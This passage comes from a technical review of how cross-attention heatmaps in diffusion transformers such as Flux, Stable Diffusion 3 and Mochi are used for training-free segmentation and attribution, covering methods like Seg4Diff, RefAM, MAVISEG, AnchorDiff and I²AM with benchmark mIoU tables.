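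*Seg4Diff* also reports that when the whole prompt was padding, individual padding tokens still attended to distinct objects or parts of objects. Using the padding map that best matched each hand-drawn mask, the method scored 54.9 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 49.8 for DiffSeg. So a token can evidently have a neat, object-shaped heatmap without naming anything.

### Stop words that collect the background

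Other tokens with little meaning can be useful because of the attention they attract. In *RefAM*, Kukleva, Simsar and colleagues (2025) try to locate the object that a phrase describes, such as one animal in a herd. They found that stop words, common words such as "a" and "with", attract much of the attention that belongs to the background. Averaging the stop words' maps with those of the other tokens blurs the result.

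Kukleva and colleagues add stop words such as "to" and "and" to the phrase, along with a few colours, and compute a heatmap for every word. They discard the maps of the added words and of the phrase's own stop words, and average the rest. Segment Anything then draws the mask from the brightest point of this average. They explain that a few stop words gather the background into one large blob, while more of them divide it into smaller pieces and leave less of it in the other words' maps.

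They tested this with the video generator Mochi on 30 videos with 244 descriptions. The table shows how often the brightest point fell inside the right object:

| Added to the phrase | Correct points (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.8 |
| A description of the scene | 60.6 |
| Random vectors | 65.5 |
| Stop words | 67.2 |
| Stop words and colours | 68.9 |

Random vectors give almost two thirds of the full gain, so most of the effect doesn't depend on what the added words mean. Real stop words do a little better, perhaps because they appear often in the training data. But the test combines adding tokens with discarding maps, so it doesn't show how much each step contributes. The same procedure improved Flux's masks on photographs by 1 to 5 points, depending on the dataset.

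The added words include colours because of a related problem. In the later layers, one to three tokens in each phrase become what Kukleva and colleagues call global attention sinks, with high and almost uniform attention to everything. About 77% of these are stop words, but about 10% are colour words. If "red" becomes a sink, its map no longer helps to pick out the red car. In about 89% of such cases, the added words became the sinks instead, and "red" became specific again. Like BERT's separator token, the sinks had shorter value vectors than words with more content (95.5 compared with 126.3), so their bright maps exaggerate how much they contribute.

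### Repairing the maps afterwards

Maps from diffusion transformers still have holes inside objects and spill over their edges. In August 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MAVISEG, which corrects maps from either ConceptAttention or Seg4Diff without training. It averages the maps from three timesteps, then compares each position with typical examples of each class. It collects these examples from 300 unlabelled photographs by taking the positions that score highest for the class's name. Finally, it spreads scores between positions with similar features, so a confident score on a bus's edge can fill in the middle of the bus.

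These are the mIoU scores on six datasets:

| Method | PASCAL VOC | Pascal Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Object | COCO-Stuff-27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 5.9 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| OVAM, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24.8 | 18.2 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 21.3 | 11.7 |
| ConceptAttention, Flux | 52.7 | 44.6 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| ConceptAttention with MAVISEG | 57.4 | 50.6 | 24.6 | 23.1 | 33.2 | 35.7 |
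| Seg4Diff, Stable Diffusion 3 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| Seg4Diff with MAVISEG | 53.2 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 35.6 | 33.8 |

MAVISEG improves both methods on every dataset, by 4.0 points on average for ConceptAttention and 4.5 for Seg4Diff. Most of the gain comes from spreading the scores. On PASCAL VOC, spreading alone raised ConceptAttention from 52.7 to 56.4, while the visual examples alone lowered it to 51.8. Spreading helps with objects that have a solid interior, such as buses (up 9.4 points), but barely helps with bicycles (up 0.2).

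Chakraborty and colleagues report the best mIoU of any training-free method on all six datasets, but they did not compare their method with GoCA. With Flux, GoCA's published scores are higher than theirs on PASCAL VOC and COCO-Object and lower on the other three datasets that both groups used. The two groups supplied the class names differently, so these scores do not show which method is better.

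Spreading scores by similarity is risky when a picture contains two similar animals. *AnchorDiff* measured how similar the attention outputs are at pairs of positions. The average similarity was 79% within one object and 67% between two objects that look alike, so a score could easily spread from a wolf to a dog. Comparing where each position attends separates the objects better, with a similarity of 22% within an object and 5% between similar ones. *AnchorDiff* therefore lets scores spread only between positions whose attention patterns match closely.

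It also starts from a single point, the brightest in the word's map. With Stable Diffusion 3, that point was inside the right object in 89% of 2,842 cases, even though the images had been chosen to contain easily confused objects. Starting from that point, the method reached an mIoU of 75.1 on ImageNet-Segmentation and 79.7 on the one-class photographs from PASCAL VOC. As with the motion maps of Jun and colleagues, the brightest point is more reliable than the rest of the map.

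### Reference images instead of prompts

*I²AM* (Park and Jang, 2024) adapts DAAM's sum to models that work from a reference image, such as those that dress a person in a shirt from another photograph. It adds up cross-attention over timesteps, attention heads and layers to make two maps. One shows where the reference influences the new image, and the other shows which parts of the reference the model uses. DAAM's scores don't work for the first map. No single token stands for the shirt, so the program has to average over all the patches of the reference, and because each position's scores for those patches sum to 1, the average is the same everywhere. I²AM instead applies the softmax across the positions of the new image. When Park and Jang used the maps to locate objects in generated pictures, I²AM had an mIoU of 24.2, compared with 20.3 for random boxes and 18.1 for DAAM, the same score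 as a box around the whole picture. I²AM's lead of about 4 points over random boxes is modest. The maps may be more useful for finding faults, since they can also show which part of the shirt a given patch of the new image draws on. Park and Jang used this to find misplaced attention in their own clothing model and retrain it.

### What survives of DAAM's recipe

Summing maps across layers and timesteps can still help, but including all of them is hard to justify. When Kukleva and colleagues left out the first 60% of Mochi's layers, their score on the videos stayed at 57.6, so those layers had added nothing. Leaving out 80% lowered it to 54.3. With Flux, Helbling and colleagues got better maps from deeper layers, but combining all the layers worked better than using any single one. Averaging three timesteps also raised ConceptAttention's score on PASCAL VOC from 52.7 to 54.4. A reasonable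 default is to combine several deep layers and a few timesteps from the middle of the run, unless someone has already found a single layer as good as the ninth in Stable Diffusion 3.

Whether raw scores are good enough depends on the model. In that ninth layer, they are more comparable between words than a U-Net's summed scores. Rescaling each word's scores to run from 0 to 1, which many U-Net methods need, lowered Seg4Diff's result on COCO-Object from 61.8 to 57.0. The test supplied only the names of classes in the photograph, so the effect of rescaling might change if the list included absent objects. Attention outputs were clearly better than raw scores in Flux, but the difference was less than a point in *AnchorDiff*'s tests on ImageNet-Segmentation with Stable Diffusion 3.

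Heatmaps are mostly no longer restricted to the prompt's own words. *MMDiff* (2026) warns that averaging over all of a prompt's tokens, including articles and punctuation, makes maps less precise, and uses concept tokens such as "object" and "background" instead. This makes sense for segmentation, where the aim is to find the best word for an object. For attribution, it removes the connection between word and image that made DAAM's maps interesting, because a concept token, like the word "mouth" in OVAM's monkey example, never affects the image.
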